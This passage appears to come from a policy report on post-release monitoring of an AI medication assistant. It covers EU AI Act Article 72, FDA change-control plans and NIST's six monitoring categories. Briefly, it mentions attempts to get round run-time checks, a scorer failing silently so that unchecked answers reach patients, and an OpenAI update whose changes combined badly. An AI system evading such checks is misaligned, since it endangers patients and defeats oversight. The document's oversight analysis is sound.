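Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a system for monitoring it after release, in proportion to the risks (European Commission, *Article 72* page, including the amendments of July 2026). The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which could include a run-time scorer from a different supplier.

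The provider must base this work on a written plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The article gives no alarm levels or sample sizes. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. Providers that already monitor a product under certain other EU laws may add the new elements to their existing plan, if doing so gives equivalent protection.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the postponed dates. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027, only three months after the deadline for the template. Rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The date for a medication assistant would depend on how the law classifies it.

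Article 72 seems to fall outside the postponement, though this is an inference. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out their requirements and the duties of their providers, whereas Article 72 is in Chapter IX. In practice, Article 72 probably has little effect before the later dates, because a provider can't check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

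### Change control in the United States

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to FDA, which would make regular retraining of an AI device slow. Under FDA's guidance on change control, manufacturers can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again.

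In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The assessment should cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's update shows why this matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

A hybrid pipeline could fit such a plan if the changes are narrow. A manufacturer might list retraining the policy every six months on new pairs from the same kind of patients, with the same loss and the same tests. Replacing the reward model with one from a different base model, or moving from offline to iterative DPO, would probably go beyond that plan. FDA says significant changes outside an authorised plan are likely to need a new application. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer could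 not use it to turn a tool that explains prescriptions into one that chooses them.

FDA issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, although it refers to laws and regulations that are. The guidance's questions about monitoring include how a manufacturer will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. In a summary of the current edition, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that update procedures should set out the triggers and frequency of monitoring and plans for rollback.

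All work under a plan must also follow the manufacturer's quality system, its documented procedures for designing, making and correcting devices. A revised federal rule that aligns these systems with the international standard ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026.

FDA is still considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 October. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a policy statement. One idea in the discussion paper is that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own version. For a hospital assistant built on another company's model, this would mean watching for changes that the hospital did not make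 and may not be able to reverse.

NIST's report creates no duties either. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Example for a medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The rate of harmful answers in the random audit |
| Operations | Whether the run-time scorer is working |
| Human factors | How often pharmacists approve a harmful answer by mistake |
| Security | Attempts to get round the checks |
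| Compliance | Whether an update stayed within its authorised plan |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether patients stop asking pharmacists for advice |

The examples are hypothetical, but they show that a plan based only on model scores can miss failures. If the run-time scorer stops working and the system releases answers without it, the reward and cost scores may look normal while unchecked answers reach patients. The system should withhold answers whenever a required check fails to run.
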